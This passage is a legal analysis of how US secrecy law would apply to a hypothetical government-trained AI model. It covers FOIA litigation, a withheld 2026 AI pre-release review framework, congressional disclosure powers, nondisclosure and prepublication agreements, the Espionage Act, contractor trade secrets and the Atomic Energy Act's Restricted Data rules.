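Judges once had almost no role in classification disputes. In 1971 Representative Patsy Mink and 32 other members of Congress sued for documents about an underground nuclear test on Amchitka Island in Alaska. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that FOIA as then written did not let judges examine classified documents to see whether they deserved protection. The government only had to show that officials had classified them under the President's order.

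Congress amended the Act in November 1974, overriding President Ford's veto. It required material to be "in fact properly classified" and let judges inspect documents in private. A judge must now consider the question afresh, without presuming that the agency is right.

In practice, judges still defer heavily to agencies. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, courts give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement, and the agency will usually win if the statement is plausible, reasonably specific and uncontradicted, with no sign of bad faith. One court let the CIA withhold 52 photographs and videos of Osama bin Laden's death and burial because their release might inflame his sympathisers. Another accepted that unclassified ratings of Army units became secret when put together, because they would then reveal the Army's combat potential. The Department of Energy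 could use the same reasoning to withhold a training recipe made of published techniques.

Requesters occasionally win. In 2019 a federal judge rejected the FBI's use of Exemption 1 against Cable News Network because the bureau had not explained how disclosure would harm relations with another country. The administrative law scholar Paul Verkuil found that district courts reversed agencies in about 10% of FOIA cases in the 1990s. That figure is old and covers every exemption, so it is only a rough guide to classification disputes. It also does not count records that agencies release during a lawsuit to avoid a ruling.

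Private inspection by a judge would help little with the example model. A judge can read a short report and ask why a paragraph is secret, but would learn nothing about the model's danger by looking at its several hundred billion weights. The judge would have to rely on experts, most of whom would work for the department or its contractor. The company could offer evidence that rival models already do the same things, which might contradict the department's claim of harm. That evidence might still fail, because courts ask a requester to show that the specific withheld information is already public, and a similar model has different weights.

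The order bans classifying information to restrain competition. The company could not enforce that ban through the order alone, but FOIA allows the company to raise it. The company would still need to rebut every security harm that the department claimed. In a case about Guantanamo detainees, the requester alleged that the CIA was hiding illegal conduct but challenged only one of the agency's five claimed harms. The court declined to consider the allegation because the other four harms were enough to justify secrecy.

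### What the lack of copyright allows

Federal law gives no copyright to works that government employees prepare as part of their official duties. If the Department of Energy released weights that its staff had trained, the company could copy, modify and sell them without infringing any federal copyright. But the lack of copyright does not give the company a right to receive the weights.

Contractors, however, can hold copyright in what they write, as Sandia did with CLERVER, and the government can hold copyrights that others transfer to it. A successful FOIA request might therefore produce training code that the company may read but not freely copy. It is also unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, since a training process sets the numbers and American copyright law requires a human author.

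### The withheld review framework

An ongoing dispute shows how officials can withhold AI records that they did not openly classify at the start. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for classified tests of models' cyber abilities. It also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" received them. The order did not classify this framework.

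On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House reviewed the framework with companies the next day. It planned to give details only to those taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

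Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed FOIA requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, but not for the classified benchmarks. The government responded that month. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, counted 132 pages in the response but called the result only "very partly" revealing.

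The government then refused to release the central documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a letter and Vaughn index of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. The office withheld 30 records in full, 60 pages altogether:

| Records | Exemptions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Framework text, seven pages | 1, 3 and 5 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law and privileged communications |
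| Draft executive order, seven pages | 5 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories naming trusted partners | 1, 3 and 4 | National security, the same 2015 law and confidential customer lists |

The government's case looks most plausible for the partner names. The office derived them from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence, and a list of organisations with early access to powerful cyber tools could also help an attacker choose targets. The legal advice may well be privileged too.

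The claim that the framework itself is classified is harder to accept after the official's remark in August. The office may have classified the text after the request arrived, as the rules allow, or it may argue that the official was mistaken. Sharing the text with selected companies would not necessarily defeat the claim, since an appeals court has held that disclosure to a few people might not be enough. The letter warned of "grave damage to national security", but it would be surprising if releasing seven pages of procedures caused that. A judge could read them in a few minutes, so this is a much better case for private inspection than a request for model weights. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

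Critics object more to secret rules than to secret tests. Protect Democracy argues that excluded companies cannot learn why they were left out, and that outside safety researchers cannot tell whether the government checks for failures the researchers have already found. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. ARI's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes Brad Carson, the advocacy group's president, comparing the rules to bank regulation, where outside auditors must know what counts as a violation.

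De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should keep some technical findings secret. She points out that officials have long published export-control thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She would have the government publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the time limits, and yearly statistics on the results. This division seems sensible because a developer could plan around the rules without learning how to cheat on the tests.

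### What Congress can do

Congress does not need FOIA to see the example model. The Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can demand documents, hold closed hearings and issue subpoenas. Individual members have much less power, which is why Mink and her colleagues had to sue. If the President claimed executive privilege, which protects some confidential executive communications, a committee might have to bargain for months or go to court.

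A congressional committee could examine the model's test results and ask whether officials were hiding an accident or protecting a contractor, but its members would ordinarily have to keep what they learned secret. However, under a procedure dating from 1976, the Senate can vote to disclose classified information held by its intelligence committee even if the President objects.

A single member of Congress could go further and make secret material public, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for legislative acts. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee meeting to put the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record. The Supreme Court later held that the clause protected what Gravel did at the meeting but not his arrangements for private publication. A senator could reveal a training idea this way in one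 sentence, but a model's weights would be too long to read aloud.

Congress can also attach conditions to funding. For example, it could bar the department from spending anything on the next model until the department had published an unclassified report on the current one. Such conditions work best while the project still needs money for staff and computing power. Once training is finished, storing the weights costs almost nothing, so threatening to cut the budget would give Congress less influence over their release.

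Expiring laws give Congress similar leverage. Executive Order 14409 also led to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information on software flaws. According to Protect Democracy, the clearinghouse depends on legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official admitted that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without them. Congress could have demanded disclosure of the programme's terms in return for renewing the protections.

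The most direct route is a statute that orders the department to publish the model. Congress has done this for other secrets. A 1992 law required agencies to release records on President Kennedy's assassination, with full disclosure due by 2017, but it let the President postpone release to prevent certain harms, and presidents did so. In 2023 Congress ordered the intelligence director to declassify information on possible links between a laboratory in Wuhan and the origin of COVID-19. President Biden signed the bill but said he would apply it consistently with his constitutional authority to protect national security information. The director published a short report.

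A law to release the weights would have a constitutional basis that these earlier laws mostly lacked. The Constitution gives Congress power to dispose of federal property and make rules for it, and the weights in this example are government property. The President could reply that the commander in chief controls military secrets, which would raise the question that *Egan* left open. Congress would have a stronger case if the model were a general scientific tool than if the armed forces relied on it. If the law also exposed the contractor's older trade secrets, the government might have to compensate the contractor for taking its property.

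Such a law would also need a deadline, narrow exceptions and a clear right to sue, or the department could delay with little consequence. A president who wanted to keep the model secret would probably veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto, as it did with the FOIA amendments in 1974.

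## Binding employees and contractors who have had access

The government has more legal power over people it has let into a secret project than over anyone else. An engineer joining the example project would have to pass a background investigation for a security clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement before she saw any classified file. She might also have to submit her writings for government approval before publishing them, a duty called prepublication review. If she broke these promises, she could lose her clearance, her job and any money she earned from the disclosure, and a court could send her to prison.

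Officials can revoke a clearance without proving a crime, and since *Egan* the appeals board for federal employees cannot review their reasons. But losing a clearance has little effect on an engineer who has already left for a company with no classified work.

### The nondisclosure agreement

U.S. federal staff and contractors sign the same two-page form, the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. It covers classified information whether it is marked, unmarked or spoken, so it applies to a classified training method that a colleague only explained at a whiteboard. It also covers information still awaiting a classification decision. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorised official before disclosing it. They also assign to the government any payment they receive for an unauthorised disclosure. These duties last for life unless an official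 releases the signer in writing.

The form leaves whistleblower laws in place. If the engineer thought the model seriously endangered public safety, she could report it to an inspector general, but the form gives her no right to share classified details with a reporter.

The form does not require her to submit everything she writes. A separate agreement requires signers to submit writings that touch on intelligence sources and methods, and several agencies have broader rules. The Defense Department's rules, for example, cover contractors as well as employees. If the Department of Energy wanted to see every conference paper by a former project engineer, it would be safer to require this in the project's own agreements.

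### Why courts enforce these promises

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency, then offered publishers an article and a book outline about his own experiences. A CIA agent obtained copies of both, according to a newspaper story of the time, *Spook Turns Writer But His Old Boss, the CIA, Goes to Court*. The government sued him to enforce his secrecy agreement rather than prosecuting him, and in May 1972 a judge ordered him to submit anything he wrote about intelligence, even fiction, 30 days before releasing it.

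In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Victor L. Marchetti, Appellant*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972) upheld the order but narrowed it. He reasoned that Marchetti could have refused to sign, though he would then have had no job and no access to secrets. He also thought the possible harm was too great to rely on punishment afterwards. But Marchetti had kept his right to criticise the CIA. The agency could block only classified information that he had learned in his job and that was not already public. It had to answer within 30 days of receiving his material, and Marchetti could ask a court to review a refusal.

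In that narrow review, the court would ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public. Judge Craven agreed with the result but wanted judges to be able to overturn an arbitrary classification. The CIA's first list of cuts to Marchetti's book suggests that Craven's concern was reasonable. The agency demanded 339 deletions, then reduced them to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*.

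The U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980) gave the government a simpler remedy. Frank Snepp, a former CIA agent, had promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He then published a book about its work in South Vietnam without submitting it, after misleading officials into thinking he would. For the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. Six justices still ordered Snepp to give up all his profits, including about $60,000 in advances. They used a "constructive trust", which treats money gained by betraying a position of trust as belonging to whoever was betrayed.

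The majority thought Snepp did wrong by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. A former agent, in their view, cannot judge alone which details might expose a source. The CIA's director had testified that sources were leaving and that foreign intelligence services doubted the agency could keep secrets. The majority added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on Snepp even if he had signed nothing.

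Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the CIA would have had to clear the book unchanged, so none of Snepp's profits came from skipping the review. This is a good objection to taking his profits. The constructive trust is also less effective against engineers than against authors. An engineer who posts a secret training method online for free has no profits to surrender. If she uses it at a new company, the government would have to show how much of her pay came from the disclosure.

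In 2019 five former employees of security agencies challenged the prepublication review systems at the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. One of them, Richard Immerman, said he eventually published about 80% of the text that reviewers had first cut from his book. Another, Melvin Goodman, said the CIA took 11 months to review one of his books.

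In *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021) ruled for the agencies, holding that the five had waived their right to object to the review requirement by voluntarily signing their agreements. He also found the review systems reasonable, comparing them to a funnel in which authors must submit a wide range of material so that reviewers can remove the small part that is secret. Because the five had challenged the systems as a whole, a few slow reviews were not enough to invalidate the systems. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*.

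The government can meet a "reasonable" standard far more easily than the test for classic prior restraints, which Mark and Scher expect courts to apply to restrictions on private AI research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review* objects that many agencies impose review on people who never saw anything sensitive, and that review often delays writings until the debate they address is over. Delay would be especially harmful in machine learning, where other researchers may publish the same result while the engineer waits for approval.

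### The Espionage Act

No single statute makes every leak of classified information a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017) describes an overlapping set of laws, of which the Espionage Act of 1917 is the most important. Its main provisions are these:

| Section | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
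|---|---|---|---|
| 793(d) and (e) | Giving national defense information to someone not entitled to it, or refusing to return it | Wilful, sometimes with an added requirement described below | 10 years |
| 793(f) | Letting someone remove, lose or steal it | Gross negligence | 10 years |
| 794 | Giving it to a foreign government | Intent, or reason to believe, that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
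| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Knowing and wilful | 10 years |

Sections 793 and 794 protect "national defense information", which is not the same as classified information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly to include military matters and related activities of national preparedness. Prosecutors must convince a jury that disclosure could damage the United States or help a foreign nation, and courts have generally also required proof that the government kept the information closely held. A classification marking helps show this but does not prove it. As with classification, the government's case would be weaker if companies already sold a similar model.

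What prosecutors must prove about the engineer's state of mind depends partly on whether she hands over a document or passes on information from memory. For a document or other physical item, they must prove that she acted wilfully, meaning that she knew she was breaking the law, but not that she expected any harm. For information from memory, they must also prove that she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A copied file of code or weights would probably count as a document, so she would be easier to convict for handing over a copy of the training code than for describing it from memory.

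The extra requirement may not protect an engineer much. One judge held in 2006 that prosecutors had to prove a bad-faith purpose, but later courts rejected that reading. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, a judge reasoned that someone with access to secrets can largely be expected to know from the classification that disclosure is dangerous. So an engineer could be guilty even if she published a method because she believed AI research should be open.

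Section 798 would matter if the government built the model to break codes or analyse intercepted messages. It covers information about the design and use of any device prepared for those purposes, but it would not cover a general scientific model. Prosecutors would not have to show that the information relates to national defence.

Prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge under section 793, twice the usual limit for federal crimes. In October 2026 they charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over an alleged leak to *The New York Times* ten years earlier, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). His lawyers say he is innocent. The example model would probably be obsolete long before the deadline for charging an engineer who leaked it.

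### Publishers who receive a leak

As worded, section 793(e) applies to anyone who has national defense information without authorisation, including a reporter. But as of 2017, the government had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing leaked secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon Papers case concerned an attempt to stop newspapers from publishing, so it did not decide whether the government could punish them afterwards.

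Two prosecutions of people outside government left open whether the First Amendment allows such charges. In 2005 prosecutors charged two lobbyists with passing on secrets they had heard from a Pentagon official, but dropped the case in 2009. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. His case shows that prosecutors are willing to charge a publisher, but because it ended in a plea, no appeals court ruled on the First Amendment question.

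A newspaper that reported a concealed safety failure in the example model would have a strong defence, because the Supreme Court rarely allows punishment for publishing truthful information about public affairs. The defence would be much weaker for a website that posted the model's weights, because readers would learn almost nothing from them about how the government behaves.

Officials can also pressure the press by pursuing its sources. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources* describes an attempt to make the journalist Matthew Cole identify his sources for a story about a failed military operation.

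### Teixeira and the problem with trials

Jack Teixeira was a junior information technology specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified material about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with friends on Discord, an online chat service. He typed out passages at first and later posted photographs of documents. Superiors twice warned him about how he was handling intelligence, but he kept his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents had spread online. He pleaded guilty to six counts under section 793(e), and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

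Teixeira could open these documents because he helped maintain the computer network, though his job did not require him to read them. Many people on the example project would be in a similar position, such as the technicians who run its data centre. His long prison sentence may deter others, but it did not undo the leak. Limiting what technicians can open would protect the weights better than any agreement they sign.

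His guilty plea spared the government a trial, which can force officials to reveal more than the original leak did. To prove that information relates to national defence, prosecutors may need a witness to confirm that it is genuine and explain why it matters. The defendant may also need to use other secrets to answer the charge. In *Snepp*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a former CIA director's complaint that the risk of disclosure at trial made some prosecutions impossible. It also cited this risk as a reason for taking Snepp's profits instead of leaving the government to seek damages from a jury.

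Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act later in 1980 to reduce the problem. A defendant must tell the court and prosecutors before trial which secrets the defence expects to use. The judge then decides in a closed hearing which secrets are relevant, and may let prosecutors substitute a summary if it would leave the defence about as strong. If no summary is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can dismiss charges.

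The Act helps, but it was not enough in the case against Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official charged under the Espionage Act. In 2011 prosecutors withdrew some of their evidence rather than reveal details of the agency's technology. They then dropped every felony charge in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour.

### An engineer who leaves for a company

Suppose the engineer leaves the example project after two years and joins a company that trains its own frontier models. She must return every classified file and note, but she will still remember much of what she learned.

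An engineer who leaves the project may use the general skills she developed there, such as writing faster code and telling when a training run is about to fail. She may not tell her new colleagues that eleven published techniques work well together in a particular order, if the project has classified that combination. She may also remember that a popular method stops working above a certain model size. The project could classify that failure too, but if she steers her new team away from the method, she might honestly think she is only using good judgement.

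Courts have long had to separate skill from secrets in disputes between private employers and their former staff. Stevens quoted a 1916 British ruling that lets workers keep the skill and knowledge they gained on the job but not their employer's trade secrets. But the majority in *Snepp* refused to apply private competition law to a CIA agreement, so the engineer could not count on this distinction. In practice, the line would depend on the project's classification guide. A guide that listed particular settings and results would leave her much freer than one that covered "training methods" in general.

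Her agreement forbids her to "divulge" classified information, and section 793 forbids her to communicate it, but neither clearly forbids her to think about it. She could probably decline to run an experiment she knew would fail, as long as she didn't explain why. But if she wrote a secret method into the company's code, she would be communicating it to every colleague with access to the code.

She can also reveal secrets by confirming what others have published or guessed. Under *Marchetti*, she may repeat classified information that has been publicly disclosed. But Niemeyer points out that a rumour becomes more credible when someone who knows the truth officially repeats it. She may therefore suggest a method from a public paper, but not add that the laboratory relies on it. If a colleague independently proposed the project's secret recipe and asked whether it would work, answering "yes"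 would give the secret away, and an awkward silence might too. She would be safest staying out of such discussions, but then the company would have much less reason to employ her.

Under the agreement, she should ask an official when she is unsure. That is practical when she is writing a book but not when she is doing research, where she might face several such choices a day. The department could give departing staff a list of subjects to avoid, though an unclassified list would also show rivals where to look.

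Investigators would find it much easier to prove that an employee had copied a file than that she had used an idea. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems developer for a CIA contractor. According to Gosztola's *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (2026), the FBI alleges that he opened at least five reports in a classified database and shared details with a journalist, who covered them in articles between March and October. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) adds that he allegedly opened classified reports his work did not require. The charge is unproven, but it illustrates how investigators can match access records to later disclosures.

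A remembered idea leaves no such record. Investigators would have to compare the company's code from before and after the engineer arrived, read her messages and question her colleagues. Code that repeated an arbitrary setting or a mistake from the project would be strong evidence. The company would also look suspicious if it had found the right recipe without any failed experiments. But competing laboratories often reach similar results, and prosecutors would have to rule out independent rediscovery beyond reasonable doubt. A company with dated records of its own experiments could defend itself fairly easily. Prosecutors would also have to explain the secret recipe to a jury, or offer a summary that the judge considered fair.

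### Building the model with a private company

The Department of Energy would need to bind the contractor as well as its engineers. Federal industrial security rules require a company to obtain a facility clearance before it receives classified information. Officials check who owns and controls the company, looking especially for foreign influence. The company must appoint a security officer, run a programme to detect insider threats, and get approval before publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract. Only US citizens can ordinarily hold a clearance, so the project could not use many of the researchers who work at AI companies.

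Courts enforced secrecy against contractors long before these rules existed. Haynsworth cites *E. W. Bliss Co. v. United States* (1918), in which a torpedo manufacturer claimed it could reveal a torpedo's details to other potential customers. The government won an injunction, and the Supreme Court agreed that the nature of the work almost implied a duty of secrecy.

The contract also determines what the government may do with the contractor's code and data. Under the usual federal terms, the government gets "unlimited rights" in data first produced under the contract, so it can use, change and publish them. It gets much narrower rights in software that the company developed at its own expense, and the company may be able to withhold that software unless the contract requires delivery. If both sides paid for the work, a defence contract typically lets the government share the results with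 other contractors for government purposes, but not for commercial purposes until a set period has passed.

All these rights let the government use something, but they don't automatically stop the contractor from using it too. The usual terms let a contractor publish what it produced under the contract, unless national security law or another restriction forbids it. Classification would prevent the contractor from publishing the project's new methods.

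### Techniques the company already had

Suppose that before joining the project, the contractor spent three years developing a way to generate training data. The contractor uses this method in its commercial models, and sixty employees without clearances understand it. Officials then conclude that the method is the main reason the example model performs so well.

The government could not simply classify the method. Under the industrial security rules, it can classify information that a company produces outside a classified contract only if the information incorporates classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. The nondisclosure agreements would not help either, because they protect only classified information and most of the people who know the method never signed one.

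As with the contractor's older code, officials could classify the project's own version of the method. The company could then go on selling the older version, but its engineers would have to keep the two versions apart, which would be very difficult if the same people worked on both.

To keep the older method secret as well, the department could buy exclusive rights to it or pay the company to stop using and sharing it. The price might be very high, because the company would be giving up part of its main business. If the government imposed secrecy without agreeing a price, the company could argue that the government had taken its private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation".

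*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading case on whether the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing health and safety data about its pesticides, and had given the data to the Environmental Protection Agency. A federal law let the agency disclose much of this data and use it when judging other companies' applications. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets if state law recognises them as property, but that whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on when it had submitted the data.

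Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, it submitted data to sell its pesticides, knowing that the agency might use or disclose them. It therefore had no claim for data submitted in either of those periods. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, it could seek money but could not block the disclosure.

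Forced secrecy can stop a contractor from using or selling its trade secret, which might make the secret as worthless as if it had been disclosed to competitors, the harm at issue in *Monsanto*. A court would probably still ask what the company could reasonably have expected, as the Court did in that case, and the contract would be the best evidence. The company would have a strong claim if the department had promised in writing that it could keep using its older methods commercially, but it would probably lose if the contract had warned that officials might restrict them. Congress has created a compensation procedure for inventors under patent secrecy orders, but no general equivalent for a contractor's unpatented methods.

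Secrecy could also obstruct the lawsuit. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies argued that the Navy had wrongly cancelled their stealth aircraft contract after failing to share what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court found that judges could not examine this argument without exposing military secrets, so it left both sides where they were before the lawsuit. An AI contractor might likewise be unable to prove what its method was worth to a secret model.

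Even if the government paid in full, the sixty employees would still know the method. Some might already have moved to competitors, and customers might have copies of the code. The older method would also give an accused engineer a good defence, since she could say she had learned it from the company's earlier work rather than from the project. To guard against this, the department could require the contractor to list its existing methods in detail before work began. Officials could then decide which methods to buy and which to leave out of the model because they could not be kept secret.

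## Nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists

Classification under the executive order begins when an official decides that something should be secret. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, requires no such decision for nuclear information. It restricts the whole subject, so it can apply to a physicist's private notebook before any official knows the notebook exists. If the example project's model could design nuclear weapons, this would be the strictest secrecy law to apply to it.

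### What counts as Restricted Data

The Act calls the information it protects Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, this means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons
2. the production of special nuclear material
3. the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy

The only exception is for data that officials have declassified or moved out of the category.

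Most of the terms in this list are broad. An atomic weapon is any device that uses atomic energy and whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes the missile that carries the device if the two can be separated. "Design" includes blueprints, the information in them, and research and development data relevant to that information. Research and development includes theoretical analysis, so an equation can count even if nobody has built anything. Special nuclear material mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium.

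Read literally, the clause on energy covers the workings of every civilian nuclear power station, so the United States could have an open nuclear power industry only because officials declassified most of the information it needed. The Act doesn't define "concerning", which matters when the data are about software.

One main difference between Restricted Data and ordinary classified information is that no official has to make a marking decision before the secrecy begins. Under the *Introduction* to the Department of Energy's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides its status.

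Information can also be Restricted Data even if the government doesn't own, fund or control it. Quist points out that a person could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it because they lack a security clearance.

Restricted Data has no expiry date. The executive order's limits of 10, 25 and 50 years don't apply to it, and the department's rules prohibit automatic declassification of documents that contain it. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, but a weapon design from the 1950s can stay secret for as long as officials think releasing it is too risky.

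In other respects the department's rules are less strict than the Act. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the director may classify new information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director must consider whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. If there is significant doubt, the information stays unclassified. The rules presume that detailed weapon designs are secret and that mathematics and other basic science are open.

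Quist doubts that the Act allows this much discretion. In his view, information either fits the definition or doesn't, and officials exercise judgement only when they declassify it. In effect, the department decides at the same time whether something new is Restricted Data and whether to release it immediately. The distinction matters little to the department's own staff, who submit their work for review anyway, but much more to an outsider who wants to know whether a discovery is already secret before any official has looked at it.

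### What changed in 1954, and how declassification works

When Congress passed the 1946 Act, it assumed that helping another country build reactors would also help that country build bombs. By 1954, American companies wanted to sell nuclear power, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Congress therefore made information much easier to release, but kept the broad definition.

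The 1954 Act changed the definition only slightly. Congress added weapon "design" to manufacture and utilization, and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", mainly to cover fuel for nuclear fusion. The larger change was to the test for declassification. Under the 1946 Act, officials could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the nation's defence and security. This test was very hard to meet, because almost any useful nuclear fact might help an enemy a little. The 1954 Act allows release if publication would not create "undue risk", so officials can accept a small danger in return for a large benefit. It also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information.

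Section 142 of the Act requires the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's powers over secrecy, to continuously review what can safely be released. The department and the Department of Defense must agree on whether to declassify data that mainly concern the military use of nuclear weapons, and the President decides if they can't. Section 142 expressly gives no other role in declassification to the President, who has much more freedom over secrets that depend on an executive order.

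The two departments can also move data on military use into a category confusingly named "Formerly Restricted Data". This information is still classified, but people with ordinary military clearances can see it. Congress has since let the departments move weapon design information back into the stricter category.

Officials long believed that they could not reclassify Restricted Data after declassifying it. They came to regret some releases, partly because India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy a separate power to control some of this unclassified information. Since 1998 the department's rules have also let officials classify new findings in a subject they had declassified, unless the findings are already widely available.

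As under the executive order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify anything. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, officials will consider declassification if the disclosure is credible enough. Staff with access must not confirm whether suspected Restricted Data in public sources is accurate or classified. This rule will make it difficult to check a chatbot's answers.

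### Offences, injunctions and patents

The criminal penalties depend heavily on what a person intended or had reason to believe. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets the penalties for passing it on, and the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* covers acquiring it, along with a lesser offence for insiders:

| Conduct | Who can commit it | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
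| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Anyone | Reason to believe that someone will use it in one of those ways | 10 years and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
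| Giving Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Current and former federal staff, contractors and licensees | Knowing communication, with knowledge or reason to believe that the data are restricted and the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

These offences are narrower than the phrase "born secret" suggests. To convict a student who worked out a weapon design and showed it to a friend, prosecutors would have to prove that the student intended harm or had reason to believe it would follow, not just that the design was Restricted Data. A reporter who received a leaked design would commit the acquisition offence only if they intended to injure the country or help a foreign one.

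The Atomic Energy Act leaves other criminal laws in force, so insiders could face more than its small $12,500 fine. For example, prosecutors could also charge a contractor's engineer under the Espionage Act. They have ten years to charge the more serious nuclear offences, the same limit as for section 793 of the Espionage Act.

The government can also try to stop a disclosure before it happens. The Act's injunction provision lets the Attorney General go to court when someone "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. Executive Order 13526 gives officials no such power over the public. Quist records only one lawsuit against an unwilling private party over Restricted Data, the government's 1979 attempt to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article. To use the provision, the government has to show that publication would violate the Act, so it still matters whether the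 publisher has reason to believe that publication would cause harm.

The Act's patent rules remove one reason for publishing weapon designs. Under the U.S. Code, nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. Congress revoked existing patents on such inventions and promised their owners just compensation. If an invention has other uses too, its owner can hold a patent but can't enforce it against use in weapons. The *Act of August 1, 1946* (1946) had also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material, but Congress dropped that ban in 1954.

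Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must report it to the government within 180 days, unless a patent application already describes it. If someone makes such an invention under a contract with the department, the government owns it unless it waives its claim. This rule would not give the government ownership of the example contractor's general training methods, because they are not nuclear inventions.

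### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

Officials and lawyers use the phrase "born secret" to describe one reading of the Act, under which Restricted Data is secret from its creation, whoever creates it. The phrase doesn't appear in the Act, nor does the Act state directly that Restricted Data is classified. Quist infers that it is from the Act's provisions for declassifying it.

The text supports the broad reading fairly well. The definition covers "all data" and has no ownership condition. Its section begins with an instruction to find Congress's intent in the words of the definitions. The offences of communicating the data apply to anyone who has it, "lawfully or unlawfully". Congress must also have expected some nuclear discoveries to be made outside government, since it required private inventors to report them.

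But Congress may not have thought much about independent researchers. In 1946 the government owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country, and almost all research on atomic energy took place inside its secret programme. A rule that data were secret from birth mainly matched existing practice in government laboratories.

A private inventor could also base an argument on the Act's statement of aims. In the U.S. Code's *Purpose of chapter*, the clause on nuclear materials refers to those "owned by the Government or others", but the clause on Restricted Data has no similar words. The inventor could argue that Congress expressly covered private property and chose not to do the same for private information. The government would reply that "all data" already includes private data, and it would probably win if the argument were purely about the text. The inventor could also cite the department's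 duty to keep invention reports confidential and the usual requirement that it get the inventor's permission to disclose them. That looks more like protection for a trade secret than a claim that the invention belonged under government control all along.

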